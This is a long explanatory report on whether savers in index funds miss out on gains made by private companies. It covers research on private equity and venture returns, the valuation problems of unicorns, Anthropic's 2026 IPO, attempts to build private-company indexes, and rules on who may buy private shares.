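- In November the Texas Stock Exchange, a new competitor to the New York exchanges, proposed letting companies create shares with unequal voting rights after they list, and easing the requirement for shareholder votes on some acquisitions. Traders Magazine's *Texas Stock Exchange Files Proposed Rules to Raise IPO Standards* (2026) published the announcement.

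Atkins counts 583 companies that went public between President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and August 2026, according to IANS's *583 US firms went public under Trump* (2026). These proposals can't explain much of that, since the SEC had made the main one only three months before the period ended and had not yet adopted it. The JOBS Act, which also relaxed disclosure for newly listed companies, is a discouraging precedent. Doidge and colleagues think it probably helped raise the count in 2014, but it had no lasting effect on the listing gap.

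Even if lighter disclosure rules led more companies to list, they would do little for people who hold index funds. The companies that must still disclose in full make up 94% of the market's tradable value, so the change would mostly attract small companies, which barely affect an index fund's return. A start-up worth $100 billion would usually be far above the $2 billion threshold for full disclosure soon after listing. Its founders may care more about voting control. If they stay private to keep it, shares with extra votes would remove one of their reasons not to list, but index funds would then own more of the company's profits while having less say in how it is run.

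Trammell and Patel suggest that governments could also make it harder to stay private, through stricter rules or higher taxes on private companies. For instance, lowering the number of shareholders a private company may have would put pressure on the large start-ups that savers are missing out on to go public. But some of those start-ups might then grow more slowly or sell themselves to a larger company, because private money has paid for much of the growth that savers want to share.

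## What private companies have returned, and to whom

Private investors funded the growth of SpaceX and Anthropic, but they also funded thousands of companies that failed and paid fees to the managers who chose among them. Savers with index funds have missed a higher return only if private investments beat listed shares after those failures and fees. Most of the evidence comes from venture funds, which buy stakes in young companies, and buyout funds, which use a lot of borrowed money to buy whole companies, usually mature ones.

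A typical fund lasts about ten years. Its investors, mainly pension funds, university endowments and rich families, promise a sum at the start, and the managers call for it in pieces as they find companies to buy. The managers usually charge about 1% to 2% of the promised sum each year and keep around 20% of the profit.

### Comparing a fund with an index

A fund's reported yearly return is a poor guide because its managers decide when money goes in and comes out. Many funds buy a company with a short-term bank loan and collect their investors' money some months later. The profit hardly changes, but the investors' money is in the fund for less time, so the yearly return looks higher. *The Economics of Private Equity* (Ljungqvist, 2024), a review of more than 80 studies, cites an estimate that this practice adds 1.9 percentage points to reported returns on average.

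Economists mostly use the public market equivalent (PME) instead, in a version that Steven Kaplan and Antoinette Schoar published in 2005. It compares the fund with an index investment that has the same cash flows on the same dates. Suppose an index doubles over six years while an investor makes two payments into a fund and receives two payments from it.

| Time | Index | Paid into fund | Paid out by fund | Value after six years if held in the index |
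|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | $100 | | $200 |
| Year 2 | 120 | $60 | | $100 |
| Year 4 | 150 | | $75 | $100 |
| Year 6 | 200 | | $230 | $230 |

The PME is the final value of the money paid out divided by the final value of the money paid in:

PME = ($100 + $230) ÷ ($200 + $100) = 1.10.

The investor put in $160 and got back $305, but she would have nearly doubled her money in the index too. She ended up 10% ahead of the index, or about 2% a year. A PME below 1 would mean that the index did better.

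If the fund still owns companies, their estimated value counts as a final payment, so results for recent funds depend on estimates that may be wrong. The PME also leaves out the low return on cash that investors hold to meet the managers' calls for money, and it does not adjust for investors being unable to sell for ten years.

### Buyout funds

Kaplan and Schoar found a PME of 0.93 for funds started between 1980 and 1995, which would mean that investors did worse than they would have in the stock market. Their data came from Venture Economics, a database that researchers no longer trust, partly because it held out-of-date values for companies that funds had not yet sold. Of the eight studies that Ljungqvist tabulates, the only two with a PME below 1 used that database. The PMEs in the other six range from 1.10 to 1.27.

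In *Private equity performance* (2014), Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan used better data, from the records of the funds' investors. They found that buyout funds had left those investors with 20% to 27% more than the S&P 500 would have, a lead of over 3% a year. *How Do Private Equity Investments Perform Compared to Public Equity?* (2015), which used more funds and newer figures, found that nearly all of this lead came from funds started before 2006. Later funds had roughly matched the market, though they still held many unsold companies.

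Researchers disagree about whether the lead has gone for good. A paper from AQR, Pedersen's firm, argued that buyout funds no longer had much of an edge. Brown and Kaplan responded in *Have Private Equity Returns Really Declined?*, using more recent data, and reached a more favourable view. The Kenan Institute, where Brown was director, summarised their view in 2019 as consistent outperformance since the financial crisis. Phalippou (2020), in *An Inconvenient Fact*, found instead that private equity funds had returned about 11% a year since at least 2006, the same as comparable stock indexes.

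The newest figures support Phalippou. In *Private markets beyond the underperformance paradox*, Thiagarajan, Im and colleagues (2026) used an index of more than 4,200 private funds kept by their employer, the financial company State Street. American buyout funds had a PME below 1 against the S&P 500 over one, three, five and ten years to March 2026. When the researchers removed the seven giant technology companies that had driven the S&P 500's returns, buyout funds beat the index over five and ten years. This helps explain the result, but people who held the index owned those seven companies and earned their returns.

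Thiagarajan and colleagues think the shortfall is mainly cyclical. Buyout funds paid record prices for companies in the early 2020s, then interest rates rose and buyers became scarce. This may be right, but State Street sells services to private funds and their investors. Too much money chasing the same companies could also explain the high prices. In the 2015 study, funds did worse if they started in years when investors put in a lot of money.

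Even the old lead may have been partly a reward for risk. Harris and colleagues cite an estimate that buyout funds rise and fall 1.3 times as much as the market, largely because of their debt. An investor could match that risk by borrowing to buy more of an index fund. If shares beat safe short-term loans by 8 percentage points a year, this could earn an extra 2.4 points a year, which would account for most of a lead of 3% to 4%. In other estimates, the risk is closer to the market's, and the studies in Ljungqvist's review differ on whether any lead remains after adjusting for risk, debt and the difficulty of selling.

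### Venture funds

Venture funds matter more to the worry about AI because they own the start-ups, and their returns have varied much more widely. In the 2015 study, funds started in 1996 returned about 81% a year and paid back more than six times what investors had put in, because they could sell their companies during the dot-com boom. Funds started in 1999 and 2000, which raised the most money, lost some of it. Funds from the rest of the early 2000s mostly trailed the stock market, and later funds did somewhat better.

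*US Private Equity & Venture Capital Benchmark Commentary* (Sample, Carneal and Slotsky, 2026) gives the most useful recent comparison. Sample, Carneal and Slotsky work at Cambridge Associates, an investment adviser with its own database of funds. The table shows yearly returns after fees, next to what the same cash flows would have earned in the S&P 500.

| Period to end of 2025 | Buyout and growth funds | S&P 500 | Venture funds | S&P 500 |
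|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.7% | 17.9% | 21.1% | 18.0% |
| 5 years | 11.7% | 14.9% | 10.2% | 14.8% |
| 10 years | 15.2% | 15.1% | 14.9% | 15.0% |
| 20 years | 13.2% | 11.3% | 12.9% | 11.3% |
| 25 years | 12.4% | 10.0% | 8.1% | 9.9% |

Over ten years, venture and buyout funds returned about as much as an index fund that anyone could buy. The gaps are small enough that the choice of index and database can change which comes out ahead. Callan, an investment consultancy, puts both kinds of fund ahead over ten years, but it compares them with the Russell 3000, a broader index of American shares. Venture funds trailed the technology-heavy Nasdaq by almost three percentage points a year over the same decade. The 25-year figure makes the index look better because it begins just after the dot-com peak and leaves out venture's best years.

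AI has since lifted venture returns. MSCI (2026) reports a gain of 12.7% in the second quarter of 2026, the best in five years, and attributes it to a few large companies linked to AI. Investors had received little of this gain in cash by then. If the gains hold, the next few rows of such a table will be much better for venture.

The average return is also less informative for venture funds than for buyout funds. Harris and colleagues found that even buyout funds in the third-best quarter of their group roughly matched the stock market, while success in venture depended heavily on investing in a top-quarter fund. The best venture firms turn most investors away. A pension fund that could invest only in the average venture fund would have earned little more than the S&P 500 over the past decade, and a small saver could not invest in any venture fund.

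These returns are all after fees, so the companies earned more than the funds' investors received. If a fund's companies turn $100 into $250 and the managers keep a fifth of the $150 profit, the managers get $30 plus their yearly fees. Phalippou estimated that private equity managers had collected $230 billion in profit shares from funds started between 2006 and 2015, and counted over 22 multibillionaires among them in 2020, up from three in 2005. Part of the gain that index investors seem to have missed therefore went to these managers, not to the pension funds that invested with them.

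### Businesses that their owners run

Most private businesses never receive investment from a venture or buyout fund. In "The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment" (2002), the economists Tobias Moskowitz and Annette Vissing-Jørgensen used the Fed's survey of families to estimate what such businesses earned for their owners. From 1989 to 1998, the average return was no higher than that on listed shares. This was puzzling because owners had on average more than 70% of their private business wealth in a single company and should have wanted a higher return for taking that risk.

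Katya Kartashova repeated the exercise in "Private Equity Premium Puzzle Revisited" (2014). She got the same result for the same years, but found that private businesses did much better than listed shares from 1999 to 2007. The earlier result reflected the high returns on listed shares during the 1990s boom. Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal applied the method to the years 2004 to 2022 in "Private Capital Markets and Inequality" (2026) and again found that private businesses did better.

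These estimates depend on how much of the profit is really pay for the owner's work. Suppose a dentist owns a practice worth $1 million that brings her $300,000 a year. If she could earn $200,000 working for another dentist, the practice returns 10%. If she could earn $250,000, it returns 5%. The researchers have to guess this salary for every owner who doesn't draw a full one. Either way, index investors could hardly have shared in the returns, because few of these owners want outside shareholders.

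### Rich individuals who fund start-ups

Gocmen and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find out whether private markets have made the rich richer. They used PitchBook, a commercial database, to follow 455,926 investment deals in 208,436 American companies from 2004 to 2022. The database lists many of the investors by name, so they could identify individuals, groups of individuals and family offices, which manage the money of very rich families. In practice, these are people whom American rules allow to invest in private offerings, mostly because they have over $1 million besides their home or earn over $200,000 a year.

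Their yearly investment in start-ups grew from $0.4 billion in 2004 to $15 billion in 2022, and their share of all start-up funding rose from 2% to 6%. By the end of 2022, their investments since 2004 were worth $327 billion, almost twice what the same money would have been worth in the S&P 500 or the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies.

These gains were very unequal. The median investor earned close to nothing in a typical year. The bottom fifth lost money every year, while the top 5% often more than doubled theirs. An investor who did well one year tended to do well the next, which may reflect skill or access to better deals. Investors put most of their money directly into companies, so fund managers took little of it.

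Such a comparison can't show that investment by the rich changed anything, since they may have just followed a boom. So the economists used a change in tax law. Under a 1993 law, investors who bought shares in a small company and held them for at least five years could exclude half the gain from federal tax, generally on up to $10 million per company. The company had to work in an approved industry and have no more than $50 million in assets, a limit that Congress raised to $75 million in 2025. At first this halved the tax, but Congress later cut the rate on ordinary shares until the benefit almost disappeared. By 2008 investors owed 14% of the whole gain (28% on half of it), compared with 15% on ordinary shares. Congress then raised the excluded part to 75% in 2009 and to 100% in 2010, which cut the tax to zero.

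Among 14,224 private companies that existed at the end of 2008, the economists compared those that qualified for the tax break with those that did not. Before 2009 the two groups followed similar trends. Afterwards, the chance that a qualifying company would raise money from a rich individual in a given year rose by 2.7 percentage points, from 4.3%. Qualifying companies were also 5.2 points more likely to stay private and in business, mainly because other companies bought fewer of them. This supports the view that private money keeps companies off the stock exchange, although the drop in listings was small. The economists found no sign that qualifying companies hired more people.

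The tax change explains only about 12% of the growth in these investments. In states that already had many rich residents, it widened the income gap between the top 0.5% and everyone else by about 1%. It also raised the value of qualifying companies by about 22%, and people who already owned shares in them then invested more. The economists interpret this as a loop in which private gains fund further private investment.

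Their best-known estimate is that these investors' extra returns explain 26% of the growth in the richest 0.5%'s share of American wealth from 2010 to 2022. That share grew by 6.8%, from about 22% to 23% of the total. They estimate that it would have grown by 5.0% if the same people had put the same money into the Nasdaq 100 on the same dates. The difference is only about 0.4 percentage points of national wealth.

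The estimate also assumes that PitchBook misses most of the gains. Taxpayers excluded $152 billion under the tax break from 2012 to 2022, but the investments in PitchBook could account for only $28 billion, so the economists multiplied all the PitchBook gains by 5.4. Without that step, the extra returns explain 5% of the growth instead of 26%. Founders and employees can claim the same tax break on their own shares, so part of the missing $124 billion probably belongs to them. If so, the true figure for outside investors is between 5% and 26%.

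The result also depends on the end date. The Nasdaq 100 fell by about a third in 2022, and private valuations usually adjust more slowly, which makes private investments look better at the end of that year. In 2023 start-up investments did much worse than the index. When the economists applied that year's gap to the whole period, they found that private investing would have slowed the growth in the top 0.5%'s share by 11% instead of speeding it up. They also held everything else fixed, including share prices, wages and companies' decisions to list, even though their own evidence shows that private investment affects whether companies remain private.

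The direction of the result is believable for the years studied, and 5% to 26% is a fair range for its size. But in the same data, the median investor would have done better in an index fund.

### How much of Anthropic's growth came before its IPO

Anthropic, which sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, shows what savers can miss when a private company succeeds. Private investors valued it at about $4.1 billion in May 2023, and others bought in at $380 billion in February 2026. The IPO price was $83 a share. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the shares closed 17% higher on the first day, making the company worth roughly $1.75 trillion. That implies a value of about $1.5 trillion at the IPO price. The shares fell below $83 within a week, but *Fortune* reported that by December 4 they were about 45% above it, or around $120.

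| Period | Value at start | Value at end | Increase | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to February 2026 | $4.1 billion | $380 billion | $376 billion | 93 |
| February 2026 to the IPO | $380 billion | $1,500 billion | $1,120 billion | 3.9 |
| IPO to December 4, 2026 | $1,500 billion | $2,175 billion | $675 billion | 1.45 |

In dollars, 69% of the increase since May 2023 came before the IPO and 31% in the two weeks after it. The gap is much wider in multiples, at about 366 before the IPO and 1.45 after. A saver who bought at the first day's closing price gained even less, 24%. These figures depend on the day chosen, and a week after the IPO the gain from listing was negative.

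No early investor made 366 times her money, however. Part of the rise was money from new shareholders, who diluted her stake. Gocmen and colleagues correct for this by comparing a company's value just before each new investment with its value just after the previous one. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion after a sale of shares in March 2025. It raised $13 billion that September, which took it to $183 billion, and $30 billion in February 2026, which took it to $380 billion. The return per share was therefore

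(170 ÷ 61.5) × (350 ÷ 183) = 5.3,

while the company's value had grown 6.2-fold. Shares given to employees reduce the return further.

Index investors did much better with Amazon. The venture firm Kleiner Perkins paid $8 million for about 13% of the company in 1996, valuing it at roughly $60 million. A year later it listed at about $440 million, seven times as much. By the end of 2025 it was worth around $2.5 trillion, so nearly all the increase in its dollar value came after the IPO. Each share had risen about 3,100-fold since the IPO, from 7.5 cents (adjusted for later share splits) to $231. If Anthropic's shares rose as much from their offer price, the company would be worth 67 times as much as all the listed companies in America at the end of 2025.

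Both companies are examples chosen after the fact. An investor in May 2023 could not have known which start-up would do as well as Anthropic. If she had put equal sums into 400 start-ups, and all but Anthropic had failed, she would have lost money. Amazon is just as unusual among listed companies, most of which returned less than Treasury bills in Bessembinder's data. The fair comparison is between all the start-ups and all the listed shares that an investor could have bought at the time. Over the past ten years, venture funds and the S&P 500 returned about the same.

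A saver with an index fund would have owned only a small fraction of Anthropic, so the dollar gain matters more to her than the multiple. Anthropic's value grew by about $1.5 trillion before its IPO, including at least $46.5 billion that investors had paid in. That growth equals about 2% of the $69.5 trillion that listed American companies were worth at the end of 2025. If an index fund could have owned the same fraction of Anthropic as of every listed company since 2023, a saver with $10,000 would have had roughly $200 more. She already had some of that gain through Alphabet and Amazon, which owned part of Anthropic. Missing such gains would change her standard of living only if there were many companies of this size, or a few much larger ones.

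## Whether private companies can be put into an index

The estimate that a saver missed $200 on Anthropic assumes that a fund could have bought the same fraction of Anthropic as of every listed company. Such a fund needs a list of companies, a price for each and shares it is allowed to buy. A usable list of large private companies now exists, but their prices are doubtful, and buying their shares is an even greater obstacle.

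### The list

No American register lists every young company's shareholders and number of shares. States record that a company exists but generally not who owns it. A company that sells shares privately usually has to tell the SEC how much it raised, but not the share price. Commercial databases such as PitchBook piece together the rest from these SEC filings, news reports and investors' disclosures.

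Even a perfect register would leave an index provider with too many companies to choose from. Americans file more than five million applications to start a business each year, and fewer than one in 2,000 new firms ever lists or sells itself successfully. Providers therefore mostly start from companies that venture funds have already backed. To include companies earlier, a provider would have to judge start-ups at the seed stage, when they first raise money from outsiders. In Kauffman Fellows' *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019), Othman, then head of data science at a platform where wealthy people invest in start-ups, describes a typical seed deal as two founders with a presentation and six months of spare-time work, sometimes before they have set up a company.

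An important company can stay off such a list for years. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with no shares to sell, and took its first outside investors in 2019. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose model caused share prices to fall in January 2025, had been funded by its founder's hedge fund, so databases had no funding round to record.

This matters less than it seems for a saver concerned with dollar gains. A company that grows to $1.5 trillion makes more than 99.9% of its dollar gain after reaching $1 billion, and databases and journalists have usually noticed it by then. An index of unicorns, private companies worth at least $1 billion, could have included Anthropic by May 2023, when it was worth $4.1 billion.

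### What a funding round says about value

A start-up typically sells new shares every 12 to 24 months. Investors and journalists then multiply the price of the newest share by the number of all shares, and call the result the post-money valuation. In October 2014 the payments company Square sold 9.7 million shares at $15.46. It had 388 million shares and options in total, so its valuation was

$15.46 × 388 million = $6.0 billion.

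Multiplying the share price by the number of shares gives a company's market capitalisation, and this works when all shares are alike. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) points out that a start-up's shares are not all alike. The average unicorn in its sample had eight classes of share. Square promised the buyers of its newest class at least $15.46 a share if another company bought it, and at least $18.56 worth of shares for each share they held if it went public. Both promises ranked ahead of every other shareholder's claims. When Square listed a year later at $9 a share, those buyers received enough extra shares to bring the value of each original share up to $18.56, while an employee's ordinary share was worth $9.

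The two economists treated such promises as options and worked out how much of the $15.46 had paid for them. They valued the whole company at $2.2 billion. At the IPO price, the same number of shares would have been worth about $3.5 billion, so their estimate may have been too low, unless Square gained value during that year. It was still closer to the IPO value than the $6 billion reported in the newspapers.

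Gornall and Strebulaev repeated the exercise for 135 American unicorns, taking the terms of each share class from legal filings. In the published version (2020), they found that reported valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and that 14 companies' valuations were more than double fair value. Nearly half the companies were worth less than $1 billion after accounting for the protections promised to some shareholders. They estimated that ordinary shares, which carry no such protection, were overvalued by 56%.

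A reported valuation can even rise while a company loses value. SpaceX raised money in August 2008, after several failed launches and early in the financial crisis, by promising the new investors twice their money back. Its reported valuation rose by 36%, while its fair value in the model fell by 67%.

Valuation errors distort an index's weights when they differ between companies, and in the 2017 study they ranged from 5% to 250%. If every valuation were 48% too high, the weights would still be right. But suppose two companies both report valuations of $6 billion, one overstated by 5% and the other, like Square, worth $2.2 billion. An index of the two would weight them equally, although weights based on fair value would be 72% and 28%.

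The valuations of the leading AI developers were probably less overstated than this. A promise to return investors' money is worth most when a company might fail, and investors in a company whose value keeps multiplying expect to give up that promise and convert to ordinary shares.

Overstated valuations may also explain why estimates of the size of private markets differ. Morningstar's *When Public Meets Private* uses post-money valuations and finds that venture-backed companies grew from about 1% of American equity in 2000 to 8% or 9% (about $5 trillion) in 2025. The Federal Reserve valued all private C corporations at $3.0 trillion. Dividing the $5 trillion by 1.48 to correct for the overstatement leaves about $3.4 trillion, which removes most of the difference. This correction is rough because the 48% comes from older data and counts small unicorns as heavily as large ones.

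Index funds that hold listed shares leave this work to other investors. Monevator's *Weekend reading*, a column on a British investing blog, observed in November 2025 that a passive buyer of private assets can't rely on other investors in this way. The saver therefore has to pay somebody to do the analysis.

### Values that move too slowly

Between funding rounds, a fund has to estimate what its shares are worth. Appraisers tend to start from their last estimate and move only part of the way towards the new evidence. Economists describe this with a simple formula, first used for property funds:

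observed return = (1 − λ) × true return + λ × last observed return.

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the appraiser holds on to the past. The table follows a private company with λ at 0.5, starting after a quarter in which nothing changed.

| Quarter | True return | True value | Observed return | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | $100 | | $100 |
| 1 | +20% | $120 | +10% | $110 |
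| 2 | −30% | $84 | −10% | $99 |
| 3 | +10% | $92 | 0% | $99 |
| 4 | +20% | $111 | +10% | $109 |
| 5 | −10% | $100 | 0% | $109 |

The company loses 30% in the second quarter, but its owners see a loss of 10%. If true returns are uncorrelated from one quarter to the next, the observed volatility over a long period is √((1 − λ)/(1 + λ)) times the true volatility, or 58% of it here. Private companies then look much less volatile than listed ones, even if the businesses are equally risky.

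A researcher who knows λ can undo the smoothing by rearranging the formula. In the second quarter, the true return is (−10% − 0.5 × 10%) ÷ 0.5 = −30%. But λ is an estimate, and it can differ between appraisers and between good and bad years.

Smoothing also moves money between savers if they can enter and leave a fund at the observed value. A saver who leaves after the second quarter receives $99 for shares worth $84. If a tenth of the savers do this, the others are left with about $82.30 each, a loss of 2%.

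### Permission to buy

A shareholder in a private company generally needs the company's consent to sell. The company or its existing investors often also have a right of first refusal, which usually gives them 30 days to buy the shares at the price an outsider has agreed to pay. A fund can therefore agree on a price with a seller and still lose the shares, most likely when the insiders, who know the business better, think the price is low.

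Some investors avoid the delay by trading stakes in a special purpose vehicle, a company set up only to hold a start-up's shares. In Sacra's *Noel Moldvai, CEO of Augment, on building the Robinhood for private markets*, Moldvai describes these vehicles as the main route for large investors, though he has an interest in saying so because he runs a marketplace for such stakes. He admits that vehicles stacked inside one another, with fees of 3% plus 30% of the profit, damaged their reputation. A start-up may also refuse to accept them. OpenAI warned in August 2025 that it would not recognise transfers of its shares made without its written consent, including those made through a vehicle.

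The shares that employees sell are usually ordinary ones. In 2016 the marketplace EquityZen offered ordinary shares in Wish, an online shop, for 20.6% less than recent investors had paid for protected shares. Gornall and Strebulaev calculated that if a buyer had taken over Wish for $750 million, the protected investors would have got their money back and the ordinary shareholders would have got nothing. A fund that bought the ordinary shares to copy an index based on the protected price would have owned a different kind of share from the one the index measured.

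New shares are hard to buy for a different reason. Popular start-ups have more willing investors than they need, as Hustle Fund's *Getting in is the whole game* points out, so a fund that accepts whatever shares it can get ends up with too much of the less popular ones.

Suppose a fund offers $1 million to each of 100 start-ups, of which 50 will triple the money and 50 will lose half of it. If all accept, the fund's $100 million becomes $175 million. If the 50 good ones are so popular with investors that they take only $200,000 each, while the others take the full $1 million, the fund invests $60 million and gets back $55 million. It loses about 8% despite owning a stake in every company on the list.

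Real differences seem to be much smaller. Othman (2025), in *The Truth About Check Sizing*, compared the size of each of more than 15,000 seed investments on AngelList with the manager's usual amount that year. Investments of less than half the usual amount did best, returning on average 1.17 times as much per dollar as typical ones. Managers told him they had mostly wanted to invest more, but other investors had crowded them out. The data leave out deals that managers couldn't get into at all, so they may understate the problem.

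Sharpe's arithmetic does not apply to this fund, because it shows that investors earn the market's return when they hold everything in the market's proportions. A fund with only a fifth of its intended stake in the best companies is an active investor with a poor selection, even if it is called an index fund.

Sellers can also charge high prices to a buyer who can't refuse. Walker (2026), in *The Hottest Part of Seed Is a Great Way to Lose Money*, reports that the median valuation in the most expensive 5% of seed rounds rose from $62 million to $174 million in a year. An index fund can accept the going price on an exchange because it is one small buyer among many, but in a seed round the few investors who take part set the price.

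### How many start-ups are enough

A fund that can't buy every company might buy a sample, but sampling works badly when a few companies make most of the gains, as they do even among listed stocks. Suppose 1 in 200 start-ups is a winner, and the winners together make half of all the gains. A fund that picks *n* start-ups at random from a large number has a chance of about (1 − 1/200)^*n* of picking no winners.

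| Start-ups held | Chance of holding no big winner |
|---|---|
| 20 | 90% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 200 | 37% |
| 500 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

Suppose that equal investments in 200 start-ups, including one big winner, would double in total value. A fund holding 20 of them chosen at random would miss the winner nine times in ten and gain 50%. If it included the winner, it would gain about 550%. The average gain across such funds would also be 100%, but most of their savers would gain only 50%.

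Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, argues for holding very many start-ups. Before fees, investing equal sums in all 1,808 early investments in the study beat 66% of random portfolios of ten drawn from them. After typical fees for both approaches, the figure was 74%.

He found that the profitable investments followed a power law. The chance that one returns at least *x* times some minimum is *x*^(1−α). A smaller α means more extreme winners, and he estimated α at 2.3. In a pure power law with that α, the top 5% of investments produce half of the total value. If α were 2.1, they would produce about three quarters. *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns* (Koh and Othman, 2020) cites a similar concentration in the real record of Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds, where 6% of more than 7,000 deals produced 60%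 of the returns.

If α is 2 or less, the average of the power law is infinite. Othman's earlier work on seed deals alone had suggested such a value, which led him to conclude that buying more start-ups would raise the expected return. Normally, buying more only makes the return more predictable. In *Startup Growth and Venture Returns*, Othman (2019) therefore advised investors to put money into every credible seed deal. In his simulations, fewer than 10% of investors who picked their deals beat an index over ten years, even with some skill.

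The weaker claim is easier to believe. No company can be worth more than everything people own, so the true average return has a limit. In a fixed pool of deals, ten picked at random have the same expected return before fees as the whole pool, because the gains of the 34% of portfolios that beat the pool offset the shortfalls of the 66% that trail it. As with listed stocks, holding more start-ups makes a return close to the average more likely but does not raise the average.

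Among 10,665 real investors on AngelList, those with more start-ups did better, which favours indexing, but diversification may not be the reason. The median investor with five or fewer start-ups earned nothing, while the median investor with more than 50 earned 11.9% a year. Koh and Othman acknowledge that better investors may simply make more investments, and portfolio size explained only about a fifth of the variation in investors' results. In the fund they offer as an example of indexing, a committee of three well-known investors chose the investments.

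All of these studies share the weakness that Gornall and Strebulaev identified. AngelList generally values a start-up at its latest funding round and ignores the promises attached to the newest shares. The 2020 study also left out companies that had neither changed in value nor been sold. A start-up's return mostly becomes visible when it raises money, is sold or lists, and all of these happen more often after good news. AngelList also earns fees from people who invest in start-ups. In September 2026 it published an article by Othman, "The Impossibility of 'Indexing' Seed", which suggests he has become less hopeful.

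### Keeping the right weights

Index funds seldom have to trade when a listed company grows, but a percentage stake in a start-up shrinks each time the start-up sells new shares.

Suppose a fund pays $100,000 for 1% of a start-up worth $10 million. The start-up then raises money in five rounds, at valuations of $50 million, $200 million, $800 million, $3 billion and $10 billion, each time issuing new shares that make up a fifth of the company after the round. If the fund buys nothing more, it ends up with 0.33% of the company. To keep its 1%, it would have to buy 1% of the new shares in every round, at a total cost of $28.1 million, or 281 times what it first invested.

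The fund's existing shares lose no value if new shares sell at a fair price. But the fund owns the smallest fraction of the companies that raise the most money, and AI developers have raised more than any other companies. It earns a good return, but on a stake a third of the size needed to match the index.

A listed index fund would raise the $28.1 million by selling a little of each of its other holdings. A private fund can't easily sell, so it has to keep cash in reserve for years or find new savers. It also needs a contractual right to take part in later rounds, which start-ups commonly give only to their larger investors. SyndicateRoom's *The science of startup investing* says that successful companies don't accept new small investors in their second and third major rounds. That claim supports SyndicateRoom's own product, a fund that buys many start-ups at the earliest stage, but it also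 describes a limit on what the fund can do afterwards.

### Indexes that measure and indexes a fund could copy

A provider can publish an index without buying anything. MSCI averages the results of private funds using the funds' own records, which arrive months late. Forge, a marketplace for private shares, calculates an index of individual companies from trades and funding rounds. Morningstar, which owns PitchBook, introduced a family of unicorn indexes in November 2022. Nobody had published a daily unicorn index before because, according to Morningstar, the shares rarely trade, the companies follow no common reporting standard, and there is no market price.

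A model estimates the missing prices each day, using every unicorn's last funding round and the prices of similar private and listed companies. According to Morningstar's *What Are Unicorns Worth*, the model correctly identified the direction of 78% of the large changes in valuation between early 2021 and early 2023. This figure doesn't measure how well it estimated the size of those changes. Since 2021 was a boom, always guessing "up" would probably have done well for much of the period.

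An index based on modelled prices is useful for judging a venture fund, but another fund can't buy shares at those prices. The Unicorn 30 Index, which Morningstar launched in January 2025, is a more practical attempt. It covers 30 of the largest private companies, which at launch included SpaceX, OpenAI and Stripe. Morningstar admits only companies whose shares already trade between investors, and revises the list twice a year. The daily prices draw on real trades, using data from the data firm Caplight and the trading platform Zanbato, according to *Morningstar, PitchBook Create Index for VC Unicorns*.

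Several more followed:

- The US Modern Market 100, launched in October 2025, combines 90 listed companies with 10 private ones (InvestmentNews' *Morningstar's US Modern Market 100 Index brings public, private markets together* (2025) covered the launch).
- A European version with 50 companies came out in 2026. Morningstar (2026) presents it as a fuller picture of the region's leading companies.
- A set of indexes planned for early 2026 follows private-market funds instead of companies, according to Nicholson, in *Morningstar, PitchBook to Launch Index Suite for Semiliquid Private Market Funds*.

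The Modern Market 100 comes closest to what Patel wants, a single index that includes companies whether or not they are listed. But it would have made little difference to a saver at first. In October 2025, the ten largest private American companies were worth roughly $1.5 trillion, and the 90 largest listed ones were worth more than $40 trillion. If the index weights companies by value, the private ones made up about 4% of it.

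Few funds copy any of these indexes. In 2025 Forge bought Accuidity, an investment firm whose fund for wealthy investors aims to follow one of Forge's indexes. But Institutional Investor's *Private Markets, Public Access*, an article sponsored by Morningstar, says that no passive option for private equity has yet been widely adopted, and describes Morningstar's own indexes as frameworks rather than products. One of Morningstar's indexes holds only listed stocks, chosen by machine learning to behave like the companies buyout funds own. A fund can easily copy that index, but its savers would own no part of a private company like Anthropic.

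### What AI could change

AI could correct the error that unequal share classes cause in an index's weights, though it can't read what a company keeps secret. Gornall and Strebulaev needed research assistants and lawyers to work out the share classes of 135 unicorns from their charters. A current AI model could do most of this work for thousands of companies and update the results after each funding round.

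Othman's team at AngelList was already building machine-learning models in 2019 to decide which seed deals were credible. Better models would help a fund avoid hopeless start-ups. But rival investors can use the same models, and if they all recognise the best companies sooner, those companies will have even more offers of money to choose from. Othman's 2025 results suggest that it is already harder to get into the best deals than to identify them.

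The costs of pooling should fall further, because much of the expense of 1,000 small holdings comes from contracts, tax forms and records, which AI handles well. Trammell told Patel that AI might also reduce the work of meeting disclosure rules, so that more companies would go public. That would be better for an index fund than any private index, because a public company has a market price and the fund has the right to buy its shares.

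Even with cheaper paperwork, a fund open to the public has to tell its savers what it owns and what that is worth, and a promising start-up may prefer an investor who doesn't disclose this information. When Kauffman Fellows asked Othman about this conflict, he suggested a listed fund that would invest in hundreds of tiny venture funds and publish only the value of its stake in each. The start-ups could keep their valuations private, but savers would pay two layers of fees and know less about what they owned.

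## Funds that sell private company shares to ordinary savers

By 2026 an American with a few hundred dollars could buy into SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic through several kinds of fund. These funds get around the rules that stop most people from buying private shares directly. They all face the same difficulty because savers expect to be able to take their money out, but the funds can't easily sell what they own.

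### Who may buy private shares

A company that sells shares to the American public must first register the sale with the SEC and publish its accounts and risks. It can skip this if it sells only to accredited investors. A person is accredited if they had a yearly income above $200,000 (or $300,000 with a spouse) in each of the last two years, or if they have a net worth above $1 million, not counting the family home. Holders of certain finance licences qualify too.

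The reasoning goes back to a 1953 Supreme Court decision, which held that only buyers able to "fend for themselves" could do without the law's protection. The SEC uses income and wealth to judge that ability, since a rich investor can pay for advice and survive a total loss. It set the main thresholds in 1982 and has never raised them for inflation. If it had, the $200,000 income threshold would now be more than $650,000. By the SEC staff's count, 1.8% of households qualified in 1983 and 18.5% in 2022.

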